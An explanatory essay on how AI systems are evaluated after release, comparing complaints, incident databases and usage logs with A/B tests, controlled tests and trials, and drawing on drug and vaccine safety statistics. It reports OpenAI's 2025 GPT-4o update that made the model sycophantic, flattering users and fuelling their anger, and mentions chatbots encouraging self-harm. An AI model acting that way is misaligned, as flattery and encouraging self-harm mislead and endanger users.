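# Post-Deployment Reports and Controlled Trials in the Evaluation of AI Systems

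## What deployment data and controlled studies are

Evaluators can learn about an AI system from deployment data or from controlled studies. Deployment data is any evidence that builds up during ordinary use of a released system, such as complaints, incident records and conversation logs. In a controlled study, an investigator decides who gets the system, or what goes into it, and measures the result. Medicine has long used both, collecting reports of side effects from vaccines and drugs already on the market as well as running clinical trials, and AI evaluation borrows much of its vocabulary from medicine. People in the field disagree about whether deployment data alone can settle a question or can only suggest what to study.

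### An invented case

Suppose a company runs a chat assistant that people ask about everything, including their health. In February, forty users complain of unsafe medical advice. The company updates the underlying model on 1 March, and eighty users make the same complaint that month. Did the update make the assistant worse?

The number of complaints is the product of three numbers: how many health conversations took place, what share of them contained unsafe advice, and how many complaints came in per unsafe answer. Suppose there were 1,000,000 health conversations in February, 0.2% of them contained unsafe advice, and there was one complaint for every 50 unsafe answers. That gives 2,000 unsafe answers and 40 complaints. A rise to 80 complaints could then come from an increase in any one of the three numbers, or from a combination of changes.

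| What changed in March | Health conversations | Share with unsafe advice | Complaints per unsafe answer | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (February's figures) | 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 0.02 | 40 |
| The new model is worse | 1,000,000 | 0.4% | 0.02 | 80 |
| More people use the assistant | 2,000,000 | 0.2% | 0.02 | 80 |
| A news story about dangerous chatbot advice prompts people to complain | 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 0.04 | 80 |
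| The company adds a complaint button | 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 0.04 | 80 |
| The new model is better, and the button is very popular | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.08 | 80 |

In the last row, complaints double even though the assistant improves. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) warns that raw incident counts from any source mix these same three factors: readiness to report, scale of use, and frequency of harm per use.

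An evaluator at the company could read the eighty complaints, count the health conversations in the logs, or check whether complaints about other subjects also rose. A new button should raise complaints about every subject, while a news story about medical advice probably would not. The evaluator could also put the same medical questions to the old and new models and compare the answers, or give the old model back to a randomly chosen half of the users and compare the two groups.

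### Reports and usage logs

A report is an account of a problem that a user, professional, company or bystander submits, either voluntarily or because they are required to. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, describes government systems for collecting these reports as passive monitoring, while *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes nearly the same kind of system as proactive. Both terms are fair, because someone has to set up the system in advance and then wait for people to submit reports.

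The eighty users in the invented case chose to write in. Few AI companies have to report anything. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as Mengesha and colleagues describe it, binds only a handful of frontier developers and covers only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss-of-control events, so bad advice about a rash would fall well outside it. Reports can also come from people who aren't users. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) calls for standing systems through which the public can report problems with a particular AI product, and its possible reporters include the families of ChatGPT users and the patients of doctors who use AI to take notes. Reports can cover near misses too. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) counts events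 that could have caused harm along with those that did.

Records in public incident databases are looser evidence than complaints. The AI Incident Database draws on news stories, and one entry may stand for one person or for thousands, so the number of entries per year can show a very different trend from the number of harms. Mengesha and colleagues had a language model search the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The search found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The estimated number of harms behind those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, because three of the 2025 entries were composites, including one based on an OpenAI statement about numbers of users.

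Usage logs are the records of interactions that the operator keeps whether or not anyone complains. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) separates information about how people use an AI application from information about the harms that follow, and the invented case shows why that is sensible. The February logs contain all million health conversations, including those of people who noticed nothing wrong, but the 2,000 bad ones aren't labelled, so a person or a model has to find them. Anthropic's Clio, for instance, groups conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, into clusters and then has Claude label them. Dai and colleagues point out that this approach captures different things from a collection of reports, which people file because something seemed wrong to them. Logs also end with the conversation, so they can show that the assistant recommended a dose but not whether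 anyone took it.

### What goes wrong between a count and a conclusion

The denominator is the number of uses, or of people exposed, against which harms are counted. Eighty unsafe answers in one million conversations is twice the rate of eighty in two million. The company can get its denominator from its logs. Outsiders mostly can't, because for most AI harms the figures on use either don't exist or aren't public. Mengesha and colleagues therefore piece them together from partial sources, such as a census combined with a survey. They also require the analyst to write the question in a fixed form, "among these subjects, in this situation, how many harmful events per period?" For the assistant, that would be "among health conversations with the assistant, how many per month contain unsafe advice?" If the plausible answers span more than a factor of a hundred, they recommend giving no estimate.

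The reporting rate is the share of harmful events that lead to a report. In February it was 2%, provided that every complaint was justified. Some won't have been, since people also complain about sound advice they didn't like. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a second quantity, the report-to-incidence ratio, which is the probability that a person files a report divided by the probability that a person suffers the harm. It counts mistaken reports along with justified ones. If ten of the forty February complaints were mistaken, the ratio is still 40 reports to 2,000 harmful events, or 2%, but the reporting rate is only 30 to 2,000, or 1.5%. Nobody can work out either number from the complaints alone, because they don't show how many harmful events there were.

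A low reporting rate does little to distort a comparison over time as long as the rate stays constant. If one in fifty people complains in both months, a doubling of complaints still means a doubling of unsafe answers. The news story and the button are a problem because they change the rate in the same month as the update.

Selection means that the cases in the data differ systematically from the cases left out. A nurse who asks the assistant about a dose will recognize a dangerous answer and complain, but somebody without medical training may follow the advice, feel worse and blame their illness. So complaints over-represent the mistakes that users can spot, and the worst mistakes may be among the least reported. Dai and colleagues observe that social media adds a further filter, because the problems that surface there tend to be the ones that make a good post. Selection is also severe in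 *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalog of publicly disclosed failures of AI agents (systems that take actions through software as well as answering questions). One independent research site supplies the largest block of its records, companies with well-developed disclosure programs appear more often than others, and cases where safeguards worked are seldom included. The paper therefore does not estimate from its counts how common such failures are, or which vendor is riskier.

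Confounding is a difference between the groups under comparison, other than the thing under study, that also affects the outcome. Suppose a bad flu season begins in the first week of March. Sicker people now ask harder questions, which either version of the assistant would get wrong more often. The share of unsafe answers rises, and even a perfect log with a perfect denominator would show the rise, but the update didn't cause it. Better counting wouldn't solve this problem, but comparing both versions during the same flu season would help.

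### Chance, and the date of release

In an observational study, the investigator does not decide who is exposed to the system or to which version. Comparing February with March is an observational study, and so is comparing users who switched to the new version early with users who held off. A randomized trial assigns people to conditions by chance. With enough people, random assignment spreads the flu patients, the newspaper readers and the nurses about evenly over both groups, so any difference between the groups comes from the version they received or from chance, which statistics can quantify. An A/B test is a randomized trial of different versions inside a live product.

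"Post-deployment" describes when a study was done, while "observational" describes how people came to be in one group or another, so the terms are not interchangeable.

| | Chance decides who gets what | Chance does not decide |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | A trial in which volunteers receive either the unreleased version or no AI help | Spot checks by experts; early access for users who ask for it |
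| After release | An A/B test among the product's users | Complaints, incident records and usage logs; a comparison of February with March |

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) supplies real examples for much of this table. It is a post-mortem of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and fueled their anger. Before the launch, OpenAI's own experts had tried the new model, and a small number of ChatGPT users had received it in an A/B test. After the incident, OpenAI planned to add an opt-in "alpha" phase. OpenAI lists A/B tests among its checks before deployment, although they run on real users of a live product. They come before release only if "release" means making the model available to all users.

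OpenAI's A/B tests of a model update measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and patterns of use. Users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI relied on the test results, launched the update, and began to roll it back three days after completing the launch. It later concluded that the A/B tests had lacked the right signals for sycophancy and that it should have given the testers' impressions more weight. Nothing in this account suggests that the randomization failed. Randomization made the comparison between versions fair, but only on the outcomes that OpenAI had chosen to measure. Users may well like being flattered, so those outcomes could favor a sycophantic model.

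The table leaves out controlled tests of the model because they don't assign people to conditions. In these tests, the evaluator fixes the inputs, or varies them one at a time, and scores the outputs. For the assistant, the evaluator could put the same medical questions to the February and March models, several times each (the same question can draw different answers), and have doctors grade the replies without knowing which model wrote them. The flu and the button can't affect the result, but the choice of questions still can. If the evaluator takes the questions from the eighty March complaints, the March model starts at a disadvantage, since users had already complained about its answers to them. A random draw from the logs would be fairer.

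### What a model does and what it does to people

The claim that an updated assistant gives unsafe advice more often is about the model's behavior, while the claim that people who consult it make worse decisions about their health is about its effects on people. Complaints tend to combine the two ("it told me to stop my tablets, and I ended up in hospital"), but they need different controlled studies. Researchers can check the claim about advice with a controlled test of the model. To check the claim about decisions, they have to observe people making decisions, preferably after assigning them to groups at random.

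*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 1,298 people in Britain worked through medical scenarios written by doctors. The researchers randomly assigned participants either to get help from one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to use whatever they would normally use at home. Participants then listed the conditions they suspected and chose a course of action, from staying home to calling an ambulance. The researchers also gave the ten scenarios directly to the models and collected 60 responses per model per scenario, so the study includes a controlled test of the models as well as the randomized trial.

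On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used those same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and the control group did better, with odds of naming a relevant condition 1.76 times as high. GPT-4o named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time when it had the full scenario, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants, who often left things out. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Many participants then left the right suggestion out of their final answer. The models are old and the participants were acting out illnesses they didn't have, so the percentages may not hold for current assistants and real patients. Still, an evaluator who had tested only the models would have expected their users to do very well.

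Effects can also extend beyond the person in the conversation. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, use misinformation as an example. Evaluators can judge whether a statement is accurate from the model's output. To find out whether people believe it, they have to study people, and to find out how it spreads, they have to study the wider system through which people share it.

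### Three views of the eighty complaints

Evaluators disagree about whether the eighty complaints are useful for generating hypotheses or for testing them. Generating a hypothesis means searching data for a pattern that nobody specified beforehand, while testing one means checking a claim, fixed beforehand, against data that could have contradicted it.

On the most cautious view, reports only raise hypotheses: the doubling is a signal, meaning a pattern strong enough to justify a study that could confirm or refute it, much as vaccine authorities treat an unusual run of reports as grounds for further investigation. (Bias is one reason for the caution; another is that an evaluator who watches hundreds of complaint categories will see some of them double by luck.)

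Dai and colleagues (2025) defend a second view, that deployment data can test a hypothesis as long as the analyst states the assumptions about who reports and how often. Their test runs as reports come in and checks whether some group files more than its share.

On a third view, the aim should often be a detailed description of what went wrong, for whom and in what circumstances, rather than a formal test. Dai and colleagues allow for this in their 2026 paper, where they list an informal reading of clustered reports as sufficient for some purposes.

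## Generating and testing hypotheses: the statistical argument

Objections to testing hypotheses on deployment data usually concern reuse or bias. Reuse means finding a pattern in a set of complaints and then citing the same complaints as evidence for it. This is weak evidence, because a long enough search will turn up some pattern by chance. The remedy is to write down the hypothesis before looking at the test data, which should be either new or set aside before the search. Bias means that the complaints misrepresent what happened, as when a new complaint button doubles their number overnight. Collecting more complaints doesn't fix this, because people file them with the same button.

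### Two hundred categories of complaint

Suppose the company in the invented case sorts its complaints into 200 categories (medical advice, tax advice, rudeness and so on) and tests whether complaints in each category rose from February to March. The update made the assistant worse in 10 categories and changed nothing in the other 190. The test has 80% power, meaning it flags 80% of the real deteriorations, and a 5% threshold, meaning it also flags 5% of the categories in which nothing changed. This example ignores bias, so any errors are due to chance.

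On average, the test flags 8 of the 10 real deteriorations and 0.05 × 190 = 9.5 of the other categories. Of these 17.5 alarms, 46% are real and 54% are false. The 5% threshold is the expected share of the 190 other categories that the test flags, not the share of alarms that are false.

The analyst can list the flagged categories and compare April with January in those alone, because repeating the test on the same complaints would flag the same categories again. Comparing April with February would reuse half the data, and a category that happened to draw few complaints in February would look worse a second time. The new test flags 6.4 of the 8 real deteriorations (80%) and about 0.5 of the 9.5 false alarms (5%), so 93% of the surviving alarms are real.

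An analyst who has only the February and March complaints could split them at random, search one half for hypotheses and test those on the other half. But a test that needs all the complaints to reach 80% power has only about 55% power on half of them. The analyst could instead use all the data for both steps and divide the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, but this lowers the threshold from 5% to 0.025% and the power to about 16%.

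| Procedure | Real deteriorations found, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 8 | 9.5 | 46% |
| A search, then a test on equally plentiful fresh data | 6.4 | 0.5 | 93% |
| A search of half the data, then a test on the other half | 3.0 | 0.5 | 86% |
| One search with the threshold divided by 200 | 1.6 | 0.05 | 97% |

Data that an analyst has searched for patterns can also confirm a pattern found in that search, but only if the effect is large and the analyst knows how many comparisons the search involved.

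### Choices made after seeing the data

Often nobody knows that number. *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking* (2026) recounts how the statistician John Tukey, who led much of the work on corrections for multiple comparisons, saw that these corrections often didn't fit practice, because scientists can't plan what they will later think of doing. Tukey coined the term "exploratory data analysis" for work that gives up on reaching firm conclusions in a single study. Its promising results were not to count as science until later studies confirmed them.

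The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot made the same distinction in *The meaning of "significance" for different types of research*, which appeared in Dutch in 1956 and in English in 2014. De Groot allowed researchers to run statistical tests while exploring, provided they realized that such tests "do not have evidential impact". Zwaan (2014) reports the translators' observation that other authors had cited the original only twice. The distinction is now almost generally accepted in fields from psychology to clinical research, according to *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025), which notes that exploration can use any data, while confirmation often requires new data.

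Kerr's *HARKing* (1998)
named the practice of presenting a hypothesis that came from the results as if it had come before them. The term is short for "hypothesizing after the results are known". Murphy and Aguinis (2019) cite surveys in which at least 30% of researchers admitted to it. The company would be HARKing if it announced that it had suspected a decline in tax advice, tested for one and found it. Readers would assume that it had run a single test of a reasonable suspicion, when it had run 199 others.

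An analyst can make the same mistake without hiding anything. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken argued in *The garden of forking paths* (2013) that a researcher who runs only one test can still have a multiple-comparisons problem, because different data would have led to a different test. Suppose an analyst reads the eighty complaints about medical advice, notices that many come from parents of small children, and tests whether advice to parents got worse. Had the complaints come mostly from pregnant women or people with diabetes, the analyst would have tested that instead. If there are 20 such groups, all independent, and the analyst always tests the one that looks worst, the chance of a false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

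Some researchers think the order of events matters less than this. *The Costs of HARKing* (Rubin, 2022) argues that the twelve costs Kerr suggested are misconceived, poorly supported or not due to HARKing itself. In *Observational Research, Randomised Trials, and Two Views of Medical Science* (2008), the epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke describes an unplanned discovery. He and his colleagues were studying blood clots when they noticed that the few patients with two copies of a certain mutation were almost all young women on the contraceptive pill. They went back to the data and found that women who had the mutation and took the pill had a much higher risk of clots than women with only one of these risk factors. Doctors already knew that the pill causes clots, and the finding helped explain why.

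Knowledge from outside the data enters the calculation through the probability, assigned before the test, that a category has really deteriorated. In the complaints example, that probability was 5%. If it had been 50%, the same alarm would be right 94% of the time, without a second test. Suppose the company's engineers know that the update weakened a filter on medical topics. An alarm about medical advice is then more credible than an equally strong alarm about rudeness. But people can think up a reason for almost anything they have just seen, so the filter counts as outside evidence only if the engineers would have named it before the complaints arrived.

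### Bias that comes back with the next batch

The 93% figure assumes that chance produced all 9.5 false alarms. A chance fluctuation in March seldom recurs in April, but a rise caused by a new complaint button can persist. Suppose the company added the button only to certain topics, and complaints about those topics rose only because of the button. Since April has the button and January doesn't, the second test will flag many of the same topics again. If it flags them 80% of the time, as often as it flags real deteriorations, the results are as follows.

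| Share of the first 9.5 false alarms due to bias | False alarms that survive the second test | Share of surviving alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 93% |
| A quarter | 2.3 | 74% |
| Half | 4.0 | 61% |
| All | 7.6 | 46% |

In the bottom row, the second test removes real and false alarms in equal proportion, so the analyst has learned nothing from it.

Collecting more complaints doesn't help either, because a larger data set only makes the analyst more confident in the wrong number. If the button caused all of the original rise from 40 complaints to 80, the true change in unsafe answers is a factor of 1. The complaint rate still doubled, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4 to 2.9 times the old rate. With a hundred times as many complaints, 4,000 and then 8,000, the interval would shrink to between 1.9 and 2.1.

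Evidence from a source that doesn't share the bias helps. Vandenbroucke makes this point about epidemiology, where critics of a finding usually worry more about bias than about chance. Repeating a study in the same way may repeat its faults, so he asks for different designs, data collection methods and analyses. The company could run the model through a controlled test, which the button can't influence. If the test has the same power and threshold, it flags only 5% of the earlier false alarms, whatever caused them, and this restores the 93%.

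Reuse and bias can also occur separately. Randomization protects an A/B test from confounding, but if a company searches the results for 200 outcomes, the figure is again 46%. An analyst can also write down one hypothesis about complaints, test it once on next month's batch, and still measure only how often users click a button.

### Harms too rare for a trial

Controlled studies have the opposite weakness, because they can easily miss a harm that thousands of users suffer.

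If a harm affects each user independently with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* users escape it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate compatible with seeing no cases, at 95% confidence, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that rate is close to 3/*n*. If a trial gives the assistant to 1,000 people and none of them is seriously harmed, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 in every million users.

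By the same formula, a trial needs about 30,000 people using the assistant to have a 95% chance of including at least one case of a harm that affects 1 person in 10,000. One case would be weak evidence that the assistant caused the harm, since people who don't use a chatbot also fall ill. To detect a doubling of the rate, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, with 80% power and a 5% threshold, the trial would need roughly 185,000 people in each group.

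Few research teams could recruit that many, but a company with millions of users could reach that number in an ordinary A/B test. The company would have difficulty measuring the outcome, since usage logs don't contain hospital admissions.

The 3/*n* bound also applies only to people like those in the trial, and only over the length of the trial. Qureshi, Mayo-Wilson and Li (2021), in *Summaries of harms in systematic reviews are unreliable*, observe that the drug trials that companies run for regulators are often small and short, and seldom have a harm as their main outcome. Observational studies can follow more people for longer, including people with other illnesses, whom trials tend to exclude. Similarly, a chatbot trial that screens out people in a mental health crisis puts no upper limit on the rate of harm among them.

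### Opposite rankings for discovery and evaluation

Because trials miss rare harms and complaints mislead about rates, no single ranking of evidence can serve every purpose. Vandenbroucke proposes two. For evaluating whether a treatment works as intended, he ranks randomized trials first, then studies that follow patients forward in time, studies that reconstruct patients' histories from records, case-control studies (which compare people who have a disease with people who don't), and case reports. For discovery and explanation, he reverses the order, because new ideas come from odd cases or unexpected patterns in the data and almost never from trials.

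He also argues that evaluators need randomization mainly to measure intended effects. Doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, so treated patients may do worse even if the treatment works. Random assignment removes the link between how sick patients are and how much treatment they get. But no doctor can foresee that a patient who has never taken penicillin will get a rash from ampicillin, so the choice of drug doesn't depend on the risk of a rash. Records of ordinary care can therefore show how often the rash occurs about as reliably as a trial would.

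Vandenbroucke doesn't extend this to every observational study. He ranks exposures by how haphazardly people come to have them. Genes are at one end, since nobody chooses them, and vegetarianism is at the other, since vegetarians differ from meat-eaters in education, background and much else. For exposures in between, he asks whether researchers can list the main confounders, measure them well and adjust for them.

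Chatbot cases fall all along this scale. Someone who asks about a dose and gets an invented figure is like the patient with the rash, because nothing about the person made the error more likely. Someone who turns to a companion chatbot out of loneliness is closer to the vegetarian. If their mood gets worse, the loneliness may be the cause. Even haphazard exposure doesn't make complaints trustworthy, because Vandenbroucke's argument is about who gets the drug, not who reports the rash. It therefore supports using logs and medical records more than using complaints.

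Aagaard and Hansen (2009), in *Information about ADRs explored by pharmacovigilance approaches*, offer some evidence for the ranking by discovery. They reviewed 79 studies of adverse reactions to antibiotics, anti-inflammatory drugs and a class of antidepressants. Only case reports and other spontaneous reports had revealed previously unknown reactions, while designs with a higher standing gave information about reactions that doctors already knew or expected. This fits Vandenbroucke's view but is a weak test of it, because the review looked for studies of signal detection and included no randomized trials and only 18 cohort or case-control studies. Researchers also tend to start such studies with a particular reaction in mind, so it isn't surprising that they seldom find a new one. And a report that is the first to suggest a reaction may still be wrong about it.

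Vandenbroucke suggests that trials owe part of their reputation to the plausibility of the hypotheses they test. Researchers start a trial when they think the treatment has about an even chance of working, whereas a search through the genome may test variants that each have one chance in 100,000 of mattering. If trials tested hypotheses that unlikely, with 80% power and a 5% threshold, they would produce about 6,000 false positives for every true positive and would seem very unreliable.

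Vandenbroucke is right about chance: a fair comparison of the track records of trials and complaint-based studies has to account for how plausible the hypotheses were to begin with. But his argument doesn't remove the problem of bias. If a biased study is as likely to be positive when the hypothesis is false as when it is true, a hypothesis with even odds still has even odds after a positive result. He grants that doctors treat sicker patients differently, and that trials can solve this problem where observational research can't.

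### What randomization does not secure

The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright think that many people trust trials too much. *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018) starts from a simple equation. The difference between the average outcomes of two groups equals the average effect of the treatment plus any net imbalance in everything else that affects the outcome. Random assignment makes this imbalance zero on average over endless imaginary repetitions of the trial, but it can be large in any one trial.

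Suppose 20% of participants in a trial of the assistant have the flu. With 50 people in each group, the flu rates of the two groups will typically differ by about 8 percentage points. With 5,000 in each group, they will typically differ by about 0.8 points. *The role of causal criteria in causal inferences* cites the epidemiologist Sander Greenland for the general result that researchers can make severe confounding as unlikely as they like by enlarging the groups. Deaton and Cartwright reply that nobody can say how large the groups must be without knowing what the other causes of the outcome are and how strongly they act.

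In *Being a statistician means never having to say you are certain* (2018), the statistician Stephen Senn answers that randomization was never meant to guarantee balance. The standard error of a trial's result already allows for the imbalance that chance is likely to produce. Deaton and Cartwright ask readers to imagine that only one of the billions of base pairs (the units of DNA) in the human genome matters and that it happens to be unbalanced between the trial's groups. Senn compares this to arguing that six sixes in a row are not rare by assuming that the first five rolls were sixes.

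The two sides are closer on this point than they sound. Deaton and Cartwright accept that imbalance in a randomized trial doesn't invalidate the standard error, and they cite Senn's *Seven myths of randomisation in clinical trials* (2013) as a particularly clear explanation of why. In a comparison of February with March, by contrast, the standard error covers chance variation in the number of complaints, but not the effects of the flu season or the button.

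Deaton and Cartwright disagree more seriously with Senn about skewed effects. They simulated a population in which the treatment has no effect on average but a very large effect on a few people. A standard test with a 5% threshold gave a significant result in 14% of trials with 25 people per group and in 6% of trials with 500. Senn's own simulation gave an average of 4%. He suspects that they are testing a different hypothesis, though he allows that he may have misread them. He tests whether the treatment affected the people in the trial, while they test whether it has an average effect in the population those people came from.

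Both results can therefore be correct. A company deciding whether to keep an update usually cares about all its users, and this is the question Deaton and Cartwright address. Their warning about skew applies well to chatbots if an assistant's health advice has no effect on most people but seriously harms a few. The average in a small trial may then depend on whether one of those few happened to take part, and in which group.

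A trial can also go wrong after random assignment. Deaton and Cartwright stress blinding, which means keeping participants and researchers from knowing who got what. A trial can hide which version of an assistant people are using, but not whether they have one. People may also refuse what they were assigned. And by itself, a result holds only for the people who took part, so extending Bean and colleagues' result from their volunteers to real patients requires a further argument.

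These are good reasons to read trials carefully, but none of them makes complaints more reliable. Deaton and Cartwright don't claim otherwise. They decline to rank methods and say the choice should depend on the question, on what people already know, and on the consequences of different mistakes.

### When to act before confirmation

People keep using the assistant while the company looks for confirmation, so waiting has risks too. Vandenbroucke attributes the dispute between discoverers and evaluators partly to the different consequences of their errors. A mistaken explanation wastes researchers' time and money, while a mistaken judgment about a treatment injures patients.

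Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real. If the company rolls back the update and the alarm was false, it loses *C*. If it waits for confirmation and the alarm was real, it loses *H*, the harm done in the meantime minus whatever it would have lost by rolling back. The expected loss is (1 − *p*)*C* from rolling back and *pH* from waiting, so rolling back has the lower expected loss when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*).

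An alarm from the search of 200 categories has a 46% probability of being real. The company should act on it immediately if *H* is more than about 1.2 times *C*. Dangerous medical advice easily meets that condition, so the company may be right to roll back an update even though the alarm is more likely false than true. For rudeness, *H* might be only a quarter of *C*. The company should then act only if the probability is above 80%, so it should wait. If a second, unbiased test raises the probability to 93%, it should act. But if half the original false alarms came from a bias that the second test shares, the probability is only 61%, which is still too low to act on.

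*H* also depends on how long confirmation takes. Suppose a real harm causes the company and its users losses of 0.1*C* per day. If a controlled test of the model takes two days, *H* is 0.2*C* and the threshold is 83%, so the company should wait for the result. If a randomized trial takes sixty days, *H* is 6*C* and the threshold is 14%, so the company should roll back first and run the trial afterwards.

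Deaton and Cartwright describe a case in which waiting for more evidence led to deaths. In the 1970s, doctors developed a machine that supplies oxygen to the blood of newborns whose lungs are failing, and mortality fell from 80% to 20% in early use. The doctors then ran a trial that shifted babies toward whichever treatment was succeeding. One baby received conventional care and died, and eleven went on the machine and lived. Others still thought a standard trial was necessary. Four of the ten babies in its control group died, and none of the nine on the machine did.

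The company can also move a randomly chosen half of its users back to the old model, a middle option between a full rollback and waiting. This roughly halves the harm while the company collects evidence, and comparing the two halves is a randomized trial. The other half remain exposed until the result comes in, so a full rollback may still be better for the most serious harms.

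## How drug and vaccine safety uses reports

Proposals for AI incident reporting often take drug and vaccine safety as their model. Regulators in that field treat reports as a starting point. When a run of similar reports raises a signal, researchers look for the same pattern in other data, and the regulator then decides what to do. In 1999 this process led to the withdrawal of a harmful vaccine from the American market within a year of the first report. For most published signals, though, nobody seems to have gone on to check other data.

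### From report to signal

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) run the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). Manufacturers must report every adverse event they hear about, while doctors and families report voluntarily. The FDA keeps a similar database for drugs, and the World Health Organization combines reports from 150 countries.

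Someone reporting an illness does not have to show that the drug caused it. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024) explain in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* that this is because a system that received only recognized reactions could never find a new one. As a result, the databases also contain many illnesses that have nothing to do with the drug.

Suppose a doctor reports that a patient developed pancreatitis after starting a new drug. An assessor may use the timing and the patient's other drugs and illnesses to judge whether the new drug was a likely cause. Software also counts the report along with all the others and flags any drug and event that are reported together unusually often. If it flags this pair, the regulator looks at earlier trials, similar drugs and possible biological mechanisms, and may want a study of medical records. *Leveraging real-world data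 for safety signal detection and risk management* (Gavin, Sundermann and Wieland, 2025) describes networks that can run such studies, including the FDA's Sentinel System and its European counterpart, DARWIN EU. Each hospital or insurer in the network runs the same query on its own records, so it doesn't have to share the records themselves.

The standard definition of a signal comes from a working group of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS). *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Hammad, Naylor and colleagues, 2025) gives it in full. A signal is information, from observation or experiment, that suggests a potentially causal link between an intervention and an event. The link must be new, or a new aspect of a known one, and can be beneficial or harmful. It must also be "judged to be of sufficient likelihood to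 justify verificatory action". Software can't supply that judgment by flagging an intervention-event pair, so specialists call a flagged pair a "signal of disproportionate reporting".

### Disproportionality analysis

Reporting databases don't record how many people took each drug, so analysts can't calculate how often a drug causes an event. Instead, they use disproportionality analysis to check whether an event makes up a larger share of the reports on one drug than of the reports on all other drugs.

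Suppose 1,000 reports name a certain drug, and 30 of them mention pancreatitis. Of the 20,000 reports on all other drugs, 100 mention it.

| | Pancreatitis | Other events only |
|---|---|---|
| This drug | *a* = 30 | *b* = 970 |
| All other drugs | *c* = 100 | *d* = 19,900 |

The reporting odds ratio is (*a*/*b*)/(*c*/*d*). Here it is (30/970)/(100/19,900), or about 6.2, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.1 to 9.3. A ratio of 1 would mean pancreatitis is no more common among the reports on this drug than among the rest.

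The calculation deals with one problem from the invented case of the chat assistant. If twice as many people take the drug, or if a new reporting form doubles every kind of report on it, *a* and *b* both double and the ratio stays the same. The ratio does change when something affects only one cell of the table.

| What changes | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 970 | 100 | 19,900 | 6.2 |
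| Twice as many people take the drug | 60 | 1,940 | 100 | 19,900 | 6.2 |
| News coverage doubles reports of pancreatitis with this drug | 60 | 970 | 100 | 19,900 | 12.3 |
| A better formula halves the drug's other side effects | 30 | 485 | 100 | 19,900 | 12.3 |
| A different drug attracts 500 reports of pancreatitis | 30 | 970 | 600 | 19,900 | 1.0 |

News coverage doubles the ratio although the drug harms no more people than before. The new confidence interval, 8.9 to 17.1, doesn't include the old ratio. In the fourth row, the ratio doubles because the drug has become safer. In the last row, the signal disappears because of reports about something else. Specialists call this problem masking or competition bias.

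The ratio is unstable, too, when it is based on few reports. Three reports of pancreatitis among 100 reports on a drug also give a ratio of 6.2, but if one of the other 97 had been of pancreatitis, the ratio would be 8.3. Some analysts therefore use Bayesian versions of the ratio, which pull estimates based on few reports toward the background rate. These versions reduce random noise but can't remove the effect of a news story.

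The illness that a drug treats can also produce a high ratio. One of the signals that Loke and colleagues collected links esketamine, a treatment for severe depression, to suicidal thoughts. The analysis compared esketamine with all other drugs, but people with severe depression have suicidal thoughts more often than people taking antibiotics, regardless of how their depression is treated. A fairer comparison would use other drugs for the same illness. Hammad and colleagues describe how early analyses linked SGLT2 inhibitors, a group of diabetes drugs, to sudden kidney injury, but an analysis with a more suitable comparison drug found no signal. Later studies suggested that SGLT2 inhibitors may even protect the kidneys.

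### The rotavirus vaccine

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhea in small children. RotaShield, the first vaccine against it in the United States, was licensed on 31 August 1998. There was already a suspicion that the vaccine might cause intussusception, an obstruction in which one part of the bowel folds into another. In the earlier trials, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants had developed the condition, compared with one of 4,633 in the control groups. The difference was not statistically significant, and *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* notes that the trials were not designed to assess this risk. But the manufacturer listed intussusception on the package insert as a possible reaction, and a search term for it was added to VAERS. The reports that followed were therefore evidence about a hypothesis recorded in advance.

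VAERS received ten reports of intussusception after rotavirus vaccination between December 1998 and early June 1999, compared with four for all other vaccines in the previous eight years. By 7 July there were 15. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, published that month, lists each case. Thirteen of the infants had fallen ill after their first dose, eight needed surgery, and all 15 recovered.

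The total was not alarming in itself. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, and hospital records from New York showed a normal rate of 51 cases per 100,000 infants per year. At that rate, chance alone would produce 14 to 16 cases in the week after a dose, and only 11 of the reports on infants vaccinated before June fell within that week. But CDC noted that many cases probably went unreported, and it later estimated that about half did. If the same was true before July, the 11 reports represented about 22 cases.

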